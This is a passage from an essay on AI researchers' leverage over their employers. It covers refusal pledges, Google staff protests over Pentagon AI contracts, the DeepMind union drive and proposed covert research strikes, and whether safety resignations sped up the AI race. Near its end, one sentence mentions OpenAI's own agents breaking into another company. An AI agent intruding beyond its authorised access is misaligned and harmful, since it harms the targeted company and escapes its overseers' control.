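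Frontier AI has the first of these advantages, since few companies can train the most capable models, but it has hardly any of the others. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for training with money from customers and investors, so no grant agency can cut off their funding. They also don't need journals, because they can sell access to a model without publishing how they made it. Suppliers of chips or cloud computing come closest to a funder that could enforce a moratorium, but they usually earn more when AI companies train more.

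AI companies also have a habit of pausing for a stated reason, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. A moratorium on one kind of training run, lasting until a scheduled meeting, would be closer to what Berg asked for than a halt to all frontier development.

### Is refusing a duty?

The Göttingen physicists said only that they would not take part, and didn't claim that their refusal would prevent anything. Such a promise reflects the view that people are responsible for their own actions, so a scientist who thinks a weapon is wrong must not build it, even if the army will get it anyway. Most people would not excuse a guard who tortured a prisoner on the grounds that another guard would have done it.

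The usual objection to these pledges is that refusing leaves the work to people with fewer scruples. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who could get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, should tell him to take the job. Williams objected that utilitarians find the question too easy, because they treat George's deepest convictions as just another factor to weigh, though he didn't insist that George must refuse.

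The case for taking the job also depends on George staying half-hearted. If his employer measures results, he will have to do the work well or lose the job to the zealot. After a few years among colleagues who believe in the work, he may come to believe in it too.

One difficulty with a duty to refuse is deciding what counts as taking part. The Göttingen physicists refused to work on bombs but promised to help with reactors, although people who can build reactors know much of what a bomb programme needs. Similarly, an AI researcher might refuse to train larger models and work on safety instead, but the results might make the larger models easier to sell. It is hard to decide what counts without considering the work's effects, which the duty was supposed to make unnecessary.

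If refusing is a matter of conscience, pressing colleagues to join in is also harder to justify. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, an MIT professor deeply concerned about SDI's goals, still urged "extreme caution" about pressuring colleagues over such research. Someone who believes the work could kill millions will find this too mild, but a colleague who signs under pressure is also more likely to back out when the time comes to resign.

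A sense of duty can make a threat to quit more credible. Once managers have rejected a demand, resigning may hurt researchers badly and achieve nothing, so managers can expect most of them to stay. Researchers who think staying would be wrong will leave anyway. Their willingness to leave helps in bargaining only if the company can do something to keep them. If they object to training a model before its containment works, managers can keep them by fixing the containment, but researchers who object to all frontier AI work should already have left.

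### Pledges about superintelligence

Since 2025, many AI researchers have signed statements about AI that improves itself and about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. No group of them appears to have published a pledge not to build either kind of AI.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 repeats this demand and adds that nobody should design AI systems that can improve themselves autonomously. Its supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. Neither document commits its signatories to refuse work at AI companies such as OpenAI.

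Company staff have been no more willing to pledge to refuse work. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatures in a later count, but it contains no promise to stop work. *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement published by the Future of Life Institute in November 2026, criticises Anthropic but also contains no pledge to refuse work. The conditional stoppage proposed on LessWrong would be such a pledge, but it remains a proposal.

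More than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Physicists in 1986 also opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative by a wide margin, but those at the laboratories wrote to Congress instead of refusing the work.

It would also be hard to decide what an AI pledge should cover. Physicists knew which money to turn down because it came from one programme. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so anyone who makes it better at coding or maintains the tools it uses is arguably helping AI to build its successor. A promise never to work on self-improving AI could therefore rule out most jobs at the company. Researchers might find it easier to refuse something narrower, such as letting AI change its own training or monitoring systems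 without a person's approval.

People who don't yet work for these companies could promise more than employees can. The 2,800 graduate students who signed the SDI pledge had careers to protect, but they didn't have to quit a job. Students today could agree not to work for any company that trains self-improving systems, without giving up unvested shares. Their pledge would have little effect at first, because the companies already employ the people who run this year's training. It would be a greater threat if the students with the best job offers kept their word for several years.

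## Staff protests over military AI contracts, 2018 to 2026

Google's staff have twice tried to stop the company from selling AI to the Pentagon. They got most of what they asked for in 2018 but lost in 2026, even though AI researchers were by then among the most sought-after workers in the world.

### Project Maven

Google agreed to build AI to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract in 2018 and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google did not renew the contract in 2019, and it published AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons, according to The Guardian's *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Vote to Unionize* (2026). The principles also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

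Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in 2026, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the principles also led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2018. Google gave the same reason at the time, but it also said that it lacked some of the government certifications the work required, so the protest may not have been the only cause.

The Pentagon soon found other suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), while The Guardian names Palantir, a data-analysis company, as Maven's new contractor. Both accounts can be right, because Maven grew into a large programme with several suppliers. Employees who wanted no part in drone warfare got what they wanted, but the protest did not keep the technology from the Pentagon, as others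 had hoped.

### Google returns to military work

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In 2024 Google fired 50 workers who had protested against the contract.

In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. Google had promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014 that the lab's AI would never serve military purposes. Hassabis later told staff that the principles hadn't changed. Google now appears to judge a project by whether its benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objects that people commit to principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later.

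The next dispute began in early 2026, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had previously used only for foreign companies. OpenAI agreed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

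Staff at Anthropic's rivals took its side. Nolan counted nearly 900 signatures on the joint letter in which Google and OpenAI employees urged their managers to keep the same two limits as Anthropic. In March, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuits against the government. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's military deal.

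The brief made the Pentagon warier of Google. According to a New York Times report quoted by Turner, some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven, and the brief reminded them of the protests over that project. They worried that Google might sign a contract and then back out again. The 2018 victory therefore still gave staff some influence over a customer eight years later, but that influence didn't last long.

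### One researcher's campaign

Turner had been trying since January to get Google to stop supplying US immigration agencies, and he widened his campaign when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies. He reasoned that Google wouldn't care if 100 research engineers quit, because its AI teams depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He thought ten of those people might be enough to persuade Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and that Dean alone might be enough.

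He avoided relying on a larger group of senior people. If several of them told Pichai they would leave, he wrote, Pichai could offer the most senior ones $15 million bonuses to stay. Buying off three people would cost $45 million, which Google could easily afford. Once a few had accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could change anything.

Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean within a day or two, so that Dean would know he had support. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body to advise Dean and Pichai. All of Google's AI staff would learn from a yearly report if the two men overruled the review body. Turner suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, and Turner says neither ever told him what they thought of it.

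He had little more success outside the company. He asked for public statements from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two well-known AI scientists who had spoken out against autonomous weapons. Bengio's office declined. Russell criticised the Pentagon on stage at a conference, but a promised poll of his organisation's members, meant to lead to a formal statement, never took place.

In late April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. Directors and vice presidents were among those who signed openly. Within days, the press reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract reportedly includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but the wording isn't binding and Google has no right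 to veto lawful military decisions. Google has not reversed the deal.

Google stopped bidding for a separate drone contract, which Turner took as a sign that the company's ethics review can still block some projects. But reviewers can't block uses they don't know about, and he argued that the military won't tell Google what it uses Gemini for under the classified deal.

Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. All three were still at Google when Turner published his essay. He thought they should explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, admit that they no longer held to it, or quit. They could reply that selling a general-purpose model without banning its use in weapons is different from helping to build a weapon, and the pledge is worded loosely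 enough to make that arguable. When Dean left in August, Turner added a note praising him for honouring the pledge but acknowledged that no public evidence linked the departure to the Pentagon.

Turner concluded that Dean had never threatened to quit because the contract lacked binding terms. That is plausible but far from certain. Turner also thinks the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so Dean could have threatened to quit without changing the contract.

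### The union drive at DeepMind

DeepMind's staff in Britain began pushing for a union when Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. On 5 May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite as their representatives.

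The CWU announced that 98% had voted in favour, but only its own members at DeepMind had voted (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The union did not say how many members it had there. If it had 100 and all of them voted, 98% would be 98 people out of a workforce of at least 1,000, so the result is weak evidence of what most staff wanted.

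The organisers want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore the weapons pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google could grant the right to refuse without cancelling any contract if enough other people were willing to do the work. If too few were, individual refusals would have the effect of a strike without anyone having to call one.

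Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The two sides had 20 working days for the talks and could agree to extend them. If the talks failed, the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can force an employer to recognise a union, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

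The unions applied to the committee on 12 November. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a staff ballot that would be binding on Google. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that managers had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a box-ticking exercise. Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

Even if the unions win, Google may not have to bargain over its work for the Pentagon. In May the company described their request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that Google now argues staff can't negotiate over which contracts they work on. The company has a good legal case, because when the committee forces recognition, British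 law requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. The unions would therefore have to persuade or pressure Google to give them a say over military work.

On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that the vote would cover 1,200 staff and was coming soon, but she gave no date. The union needs more yes votes than no votes, and the organisers hope that over half the office will take part. Because the ballot is secret, a high turnout would show both sides how many people really support the campaign.

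### Research strikes

The organisers have said they may hold "research strikes" if Google refuses their demands. Staff would keep coming to work but avoid anything likely to improve Gemini much. They would still make minor updates so that managers wouldn't notice, according to The Guardian. There is no public sign that one has begun.

Staff protesting a military contract would slow down Gemini only to pressure managers, whereas for staff who want a pause, slowing it down is part of the goal.

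Secrecy protects the strikers but makes bargaining harder. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the lab's models were already late, so managers might blame any further slowdown on tiredness or bad planning. Managers would have no reason to change a contract unless they knew that staff were holding back and would stop if the contract changed. The organisers could announce the strike without naming the strikers, but managers would then try to identify them.

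A secret strike would also require people to mislead teammates who depend on their work. Staff who want managers to keep promises about safety or weapons would, by deceiving colleagues, lose some of the trust that makes others listen to them. Staff who refuse openly avoid this problem, but they can be fired unless their refusal falls under the narrow legal protection for strikes.

### The people who left

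Turner resigned after the deal and did not take a job at another AI company. When he wrote his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left because of the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Mayrhofer said that management had "lost its moral compass".

Sofia Liguori, who joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power more efficiently through electricity grids, tried withholding her work before she resigned. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google's deal became public. She also took part in the union drive. In October she resigned, telling colleagues in a letter that she no longer believed their technology would do more good than harm.

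EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. None of these departures has changed the Pentagon contract. Liguori did prompt DeepMind to consider changing its lifelong ban on criticism by former staff. Staff told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may also have made managers gentler with the union.

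### Why the results differed

Google's staff protested on a much larger scale in 2018. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had roughly 85,000 employees then and more recently has had about 190,000. The approximate shares below are based on those totals.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 600 |
| Share of Alphabet's employees | 1 in 20 | 1 in 300 |
| What staff opposed | One drone-footage programme | All classified use of Google's AI |
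| State of the contract | Running, due for renewal | About to be signed |
| Google's response | Let it lapse | Signed and kept it |

Comparing the 2018 petition with the 2026 letter exaggerates the fall in support. The petition circulated for weeks, while staff signed the letter shortly before the deal. Some who disliked the deal may also have chosen not to sign because they thought another letter was pointless or remembered the 50 dismissals in 2024.

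Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the technology industry had weakened their bargaining power. That is probably true of many of Google's ordinary engineers, who could find other jobs more easily in 2018, but it isn't true of leading AI researchers, whom rivals were paying fortunes to hire. DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, and its human resources team worries about people leaving. Leading researchers could even have moved to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, but no group of them is known to have told Pichai that they would leave unless he turned the deal down. The 2026 defeat is therefore poor evidence of what a joint threat to resign would have done.

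Google could have afforded to lose either its Maven contract or its 2025 Pentagon contract, so their size may explain little about how it responded to the protests. According to press reports in 2018, Google's share of Maven was initially worth about $9 million, though its sales staff hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Google and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $200 million would be 0.05% of the yearly revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is about $400 billion. Google had more to lose in 2026 because government agencies now buy many of its other services, and a dispute over one contract might have put those sales at risk.

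The government also made it riskier for Google to give in to staff. In 2018 Google let Maven lapse without being punished. By April 2026 its managers had watched the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from military contractors, and a Pentagon memo had given AI suppliers until 8 July to accept "any lawful use". Turner adds that Google was facing antitrust cases, which gave it another reason to stay on good terms with the administration. But Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, so its managers probably wanted more military business anyway. The pressure gave them a further reason not to make exceptions.

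Rivals were willing to do the work both times, so their willingness can't explain why staff won only once. But it gave managers a better argument in 2026, because OpenAI had already signed and the Pentagon announced deals with at least six other companies on the same day as Google's. Turner accepts that Elon Musk's xAI would have supplied the Pentagon whatever Google did. He thinks Google might still have encouraged other companies to resist if it had joined Anthropic in refusing, but nobody can test that now.

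The demand had also become harder to meet. Google could give up Maven without changing any of its main products, but in 2026 staff wanted it to withhold its most important model from a powerful customer. In 2018 managers could also concede by letting the contract expire. Once they had signed the 2026 deal, they could meet the demand only by breaking an agreement with the Pentagon. Staff who want a pause face a similar problem. The more time and computing power a company has put into a training run, the more it loses by stopping, so managers will find it easier to agree before the run starts.

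Overall, pressure from the government and Google's own appetite for military work seem to explain the defeat better than the labour market does.

### Withholding work or leaving

For most staff, staying and refusing to do certain work should give more leverage than resigning, because a company can hire replacements for people who resign but can't replace strikers until it knows who they are or is willing to dismiss them. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers resign and it hires 50 replacements a month. It is short of 200 people in the first month, 150 in the second, 100 in the third and 50 in the fourth, so it loses 500 researcher-months of work. If the same 200 stay but withhold half of their useful work for six months, it loses 600. These numbers are invented and leave out the time new staff need to learn the job.

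Like Hirschman's boycotters, strikers can offer to return, and no rival gains their labour during the strike. If three in five of the 200 who resigned joined direct rivals, the same share as among recent DeepMind leavers, those rivals would gain 120 researchers.

Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance. That may be true of a strike by the engineers who keep Gemini running. A research strike that left those engineers at work would hurt the company much more slowly, and managers could wait for the strikers to get tired of it, or could use AI to do more of the research.

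Very few researchers are important enough to have more leverage if they threaten to leave. If Dean had told Pichai in March that he would go unless Google refused the deal, Pichai would have had to weigh an immediate loss to Gemini against the Pentagon's anger. A threat to work at half speed would have been weaker and harder to explain to colleagues. Even a threat to leave works only before managers have committed themselves.

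The people who object most strongly may also find it hardest to stay. Liguori said she eventually lost the motivation for her daily work, and Turner could no longer work on Google's models once the deal was signed. A strike that lasts for months would need people who object enough to risk their jobs but can still bear to work there.

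## Whether safety resignations speed up less careful developers

Unlike Alex Turner, the researchers who left OpenAI in late 2020 kept building AI models, at a new company called Anthropic. By September 2026, Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the AI race (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). People who worry about AI still disagree about whether the split made the technology safer or only sped it up.

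### How Anthropic began

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. His sister Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy, also left, as did Tom Brown, first author of the paper on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had measured how predictably such models improve as they get bigger, joined the Amodeis' new company, Anthropic. So did Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director.

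Another researcher, Paul Christiano, left OpenAI a few weeks later and started a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluation team later became METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems, so the departures from OpenAI that winter led to an evaluator as well as a competitor.

OpenAI initially said the departing group was planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. When Anthropic announced its first $124 million of funding in May 2021, it talked about making AI more reliable and easier to steer, and did not criticise OpenAI. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), the founders left because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), which translates a profile in The Information, reports that Amodei has long feared that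 Sam Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI.

In 2024 Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the group had not left because of Microsoft's investment or because they objected to selling products. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In Hirschman's terms he had given up on voice, although voice had sometimes worked. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people). According to Z Finance, this worry delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months.

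Both companies soon recovered from the split. By December 2021 Anthropic had trained a model with 52 billion parameters, about 30% of GPT-3's size. By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, but held it back for more testing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and released ChatGPT in November. It spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before launching it in March 2023, the same month Anthropic released Claude.

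### A faster race or a safer one

The best evidence that the split sped up the race comes from the launch of ChatGPT. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to launch one of their own within weeks. If that is right, Anthropic sped up the release of the product that set off the commercial race, even though it was holding back its own chatbot.

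Anthropic also attracted money that OpenAI might never have received. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, who had all funded work to reduce risks from AI. Amazon and Google, neither of which then owned a stake in OpenAI, later invested billions. *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (新浪科技, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks evaluating Anthropic and found that its models' scores on an index of capabilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed much of this acceleration to AI helping with the research. The figure can't show how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, because the same people might have done similar work at OpenAI.

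The case that Anthropic raised safety standards rests partly on how quickly rivals followed it. In September 2023 it published a policy requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. However, the British government had asked the leading companies to set out their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, and Christiano's centre was also promoting such policies, so Anthropic was not solely responsible for their spread.

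Anthropic's founders also hoped to influence rivals through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He wrote that after a few recruits did this, the other companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This addresses Hirschman's problem of silent exit, because managers learn why they lost a candidate. However, Amodei did not say how many practices spread this way. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) called the company's strategy deeply flawed but said it had probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

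If Anthropic's founders had stayed, OpenAI would have had a stronger research team, more cautious people in senior jobs and one fewer rival. It might have built better models sooner, but it would have had less reason to rush their release. On balance, the split probably sped the field up. Anthropic's money and chips mostly added to OpenAI's, while companies had several reasons besides the split to write safety policies. The speed-up might still have been worth it if the policies and research prevented a disaster, but nobody yet knows whether they did.

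### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training AI to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explained that he had quit about three months earlier, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better.

Zarkesh granted that Anthropic's founders were sincere. If staff believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and they will hesitate over any safety measure that might let a rival overtake it. They also have a reason to think badly of their rivals, because the more they trust OpenAI, the harder it is to justify racing against it. Zarkesh feared that this distrust would make it harder for the companies to agree to slow down.

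Zarkesh thought Anthropic's history fitted this pattern. Its leaders first doubted whether to work on more capable AI at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually came to favour progress towards self-improving AI. He believed that Anthropic had significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers better models to copy through distillation (training one model on another's output).

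Zarkesh wanted the companies to trust one another more. On 22 November OpenAI had published figures on how well its base models predict text and proposed using such figures as a shared measure for setting limits. AI companies normally guard these figures closely, and Zarkesh called OpenAI's move an olive branch. IT之家 reported that he criticised Amodei for giving it only one sentence in his latest essay. But Zarkesh acknowledged that OpenAI might prefer this measure because it suited OpenAI, and that it was only a very rough guide to how much harm a model could do.

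Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). Amodei's essay addresses the letter's main charge, although it came out on 30 November, a day before Zarkesh made the letter public. Amodei accepted that a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices but also speeds up the whole field. He said Anthropic had made mistakes but thought its record justified the strategy.

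He had defended that record in October, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised the company. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos models in February but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead. It cost Anthropic sales, but it may not have slowed work on the next models, because the company's own researchers presumably had Mythos throughout.

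The measures Amodei announced in November affect research more directly. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, safety and monitoring, and planned to move more than 100 others, according to 新浪科技. Wright (2026) reported in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that critics questioned whether the company's safeguards also served its competitive interests. Zarkesh himself gave Anthropic a great deal of credit for the delay and the transfers.

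Zarkesh is convincing about the incentive to distrust rivals, but less so about Anthropic's overall effect, because he doesn't say what OpenAI and Google would have done without it. Google had the money and the researchers to compete with OpenAI anyway. But his letter identifies a danger for anyone planning to resign and start a more careful company. The founders need to believe that their old employer is reckless, and a few years later that belief can become their reason to race it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a company could be both the best available option and not good enough, which is probably a fair judgment of Anthropic.

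### What leavers take to rivals and start-ups

Researchers who join a rival bring it their know-how, while their old employer loses their labour but keeps most of that know-how through their former colleagues. Andrey Stoyanov and Nikolay Zubanov (2012) measured how much hiring companies gain from such moves by following workers who changed jobs between Danish manufacturers. Companies that hired from more productive ones became more productive themselves, by the equivalent of 0.35% a year for an average company. The gains were larger when the new hires were more educated or skilled.

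Experts can have much larger effects when they move to a place that lacks their knowledge. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) studied the chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. American inventors' patents rose by 31% in the refugees' fields compared with the fields of other German chemists, mainly because the refugees drew new people into their fields rather than making existing inventors more productive.

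AI companies probably fall somewhere between these cases. They already know much of what their rivals know, so a typical hire from OpenAI won't transform Google. But a small company that hires the people who run OpenAI's largest training jobs could avoid months of failed experiments. Researchers can also bring safety knowledge to a new employer. VKTR reported that Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, moved to OpenAI in February 2026 as its Head of Preparedness, a job that involves preparing for severe risks. If Anthropic is the more careful company, this move may have made OpenAI safer.

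New companies are a greater worry, because they can attract money and chips that would otherwise have gone outside the field. They are also common. Steven Klepper traced 725 companies that entered the American car industry and found that former employees of other carmakers had founded 145 of them. Spin-offs from the leading companies tended to last longer than other entrants. He thought many spin-offs began with a disagreement about strategy, as Anthropic did. Henry Ford left the Henry Ford Company in 1902 after quarrelling with its investors and founded the Ford Motor Company the next year. The investors turned the old company into Cadillac, and both carmakers succeeded.

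A mass resignation can threaten an employer's survival without slowing down the technology it develops. Eight researchers left William Shockley's semiconductor laboratory in 1957 and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Shockley's company never became a commercial success, but Fairchild did, and two of the eight later left it to found Intel.

### Who remains at the old company

Ordinary turnover hardly changes an AI company's mix of worried and unworried staff, whereas Hirschman's public school got worse as its most demanding parents left. In the earlier example, 38 of the 200 worried researchers and 100 of the 800 others left in a year, so the worried share of researchers fell only from 20% to 19%.

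A joint resignation changes the mix of staff much more. If 150 of the 200 worried researchers leave together, the 50 who stay make up 6% of the remaining staff. They will find it harder to win an argument in a meeting, and they couldn't organise another pledge that needed 100 signatures. Managers who can survive the first walkout may therefore not face a second.

OpenAI's history is the closest thing to evidence on what happens after people resign over safety, and it is mixed. In January 2021, within weeks of Anthropic's founders leaving, OpenAI hired Jan Leike to lead its alignment work. Leike later resigned over safety himself, so OpenAI had not replaced them with someone careless. OpenAI also spent months working on GPT-4's safety after the founders left.

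OpenAI seemed less careful after the departures of 2024, when it broke up its long-term safety teams. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some people testing OpenAI's models for dangers had only days, while GPT-4's testers had been given months. But competition had also increased, which could have shortened the tests even if everyone had stayed. By late 2026 OpenAI was again asking for limits on how fast models improve, and Zarkesh wrote that Anthropic's competitors had come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. So a company that loses many of its most cautious people can become less careful for a time, but later events, such as its own agents breaking into another company, can make it more cautious again.

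### How resignations can slow the field

A resignation slows the field most directly when the researcher was making AI more capable and stops doing so. Zarkesh's job was to help other researchers at Anthropic work faster, so his departure may have slowed the company a little. Joe Benton's departure probably did not slow it, at least directly, because Benton worked on its safety team. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may release its next model just as soon but with fewer checks.

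In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton announced a move to METR, expecting to do more good by inspecting AI companies from outside. Benton argued that politicians won't restrain these companies while nobody outside can see what they are doing. Josh Engels also moved into independent safety research that September, after working at Google, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Such moves don't give a rival more staff to build models. If METR's findings lead companies or governments to slow down, one researcher there could slow AI development far more than one who stopped working.

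Companies can get a similar result by moving capability researchers to safety work. If progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.4, as in the earlier estimates of what a company loses when researchers leave, a company that moves 10% of its capability researchers slows down by about 4%, because 0.9^0.4 is about 0.96. No rival gains anyone, and the company does more safety work. Staff considering a joint resignation could demand a transfer like this first. Managers might accept it more readily than a pause, and staff could verify it by counting how many people worked in each area.

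Resignations can also slow companies through public pressure. By 9 September, Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Amodei published his first call to slow down days later. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he had become convinced over several months, partly because of AI's rapid progress since the summer. Coxon may have affected the timing of the call more than Amodei's decision to make it.

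### Two equal companies

The same formula can show how these effects add up when researchers move. Suppose two companies have equal numbers of equally good researchers, and neither changes how many chips it uses. If 30% of the researchers at one company join the other, the first has 0.7 times its old research staff and the second has 1.3 times. Their speeds become

0.7^0.4 = 0.867 and 1.3^0.4 = 1.111

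The first company slows down by about 13% and the second speeds up by about 11%, so their average speed falls by only 1%. It falls because of diminishing returns, since the second company already had enough people for its most useful tasks. If the arrivals also bring know-how that makes the second company 2% more efficient, the average speed doesn't fall.

If the 30% leave the industry instead, the first company still slows by 13% and the second continues at the same speed, so their average speed falls by nearly 7%. However, the fastest company is no slower than before, which matters if the danger comes from whichever company is ahead. If the company that loses staff starts with a four-month lead, it stays ahead for about two and a half years if the leavers quit the industry, as in the earlier estimate, but for only about 16 months if they all join its rival.

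Whether any of this makes people safer depends on which company is more careful. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of progress at the less careful company is twice as dangerous as a unit at the more careful one. If the more careful company's normal danger counts as 1 and the other's as 2, the total starts at 3. The last two columns show how that total changes.

| Where the 30% go | Company they leave | Other company | Total danger if they leave the careful company | Total danger if they leave the less careful one |
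|---|---|---|---|---|
| All join the other company | −13% | +11% | +3% | −5% |
| Half join it, half leave the industry | −13% | +6% | −1% | −7% |
| All leave the industry | −13% | 0% | −4% | −9% |
| All join the other company, and their old employer replaces them | 0% | +11% | +7% | +4% |

So if researchers at a careful company all join a less careful one, they make matters slightly worse. But total danger falls, even when everyone moves, if the rival is less than about 1.2 times as dangerous per unit of progress. Zarkesh's disagreement with his old colleagues about OpenAI therefore matters. Someone who thinks OpenAI is three times as dangerous as Anthropic should never move there to work on capabilities, while someone who thinks they are about equally dangerous has little to fear from moving.

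The last row is the worst outcome for anyone who wants a pause. If the old employer fills every vacancy with people from outside the field, the walkout adds staff to the industry. Total danger then rises even when the leavers move from the less careful company to the careful one. Staff planning to resign therefore have good reason to include people their employer can't quickly replace, even if they don't expect managers to give in.

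The calculation also assumes that researchers who leave the careful company for the less careful one don't change how their new employer behaves. If they made it about 4% safer per unit of progress, total danger would return to its original level. A safety researcher might achieve that, particularly in a job like Scandinaro's, but an engineer who speeds up training probably wouldn't.

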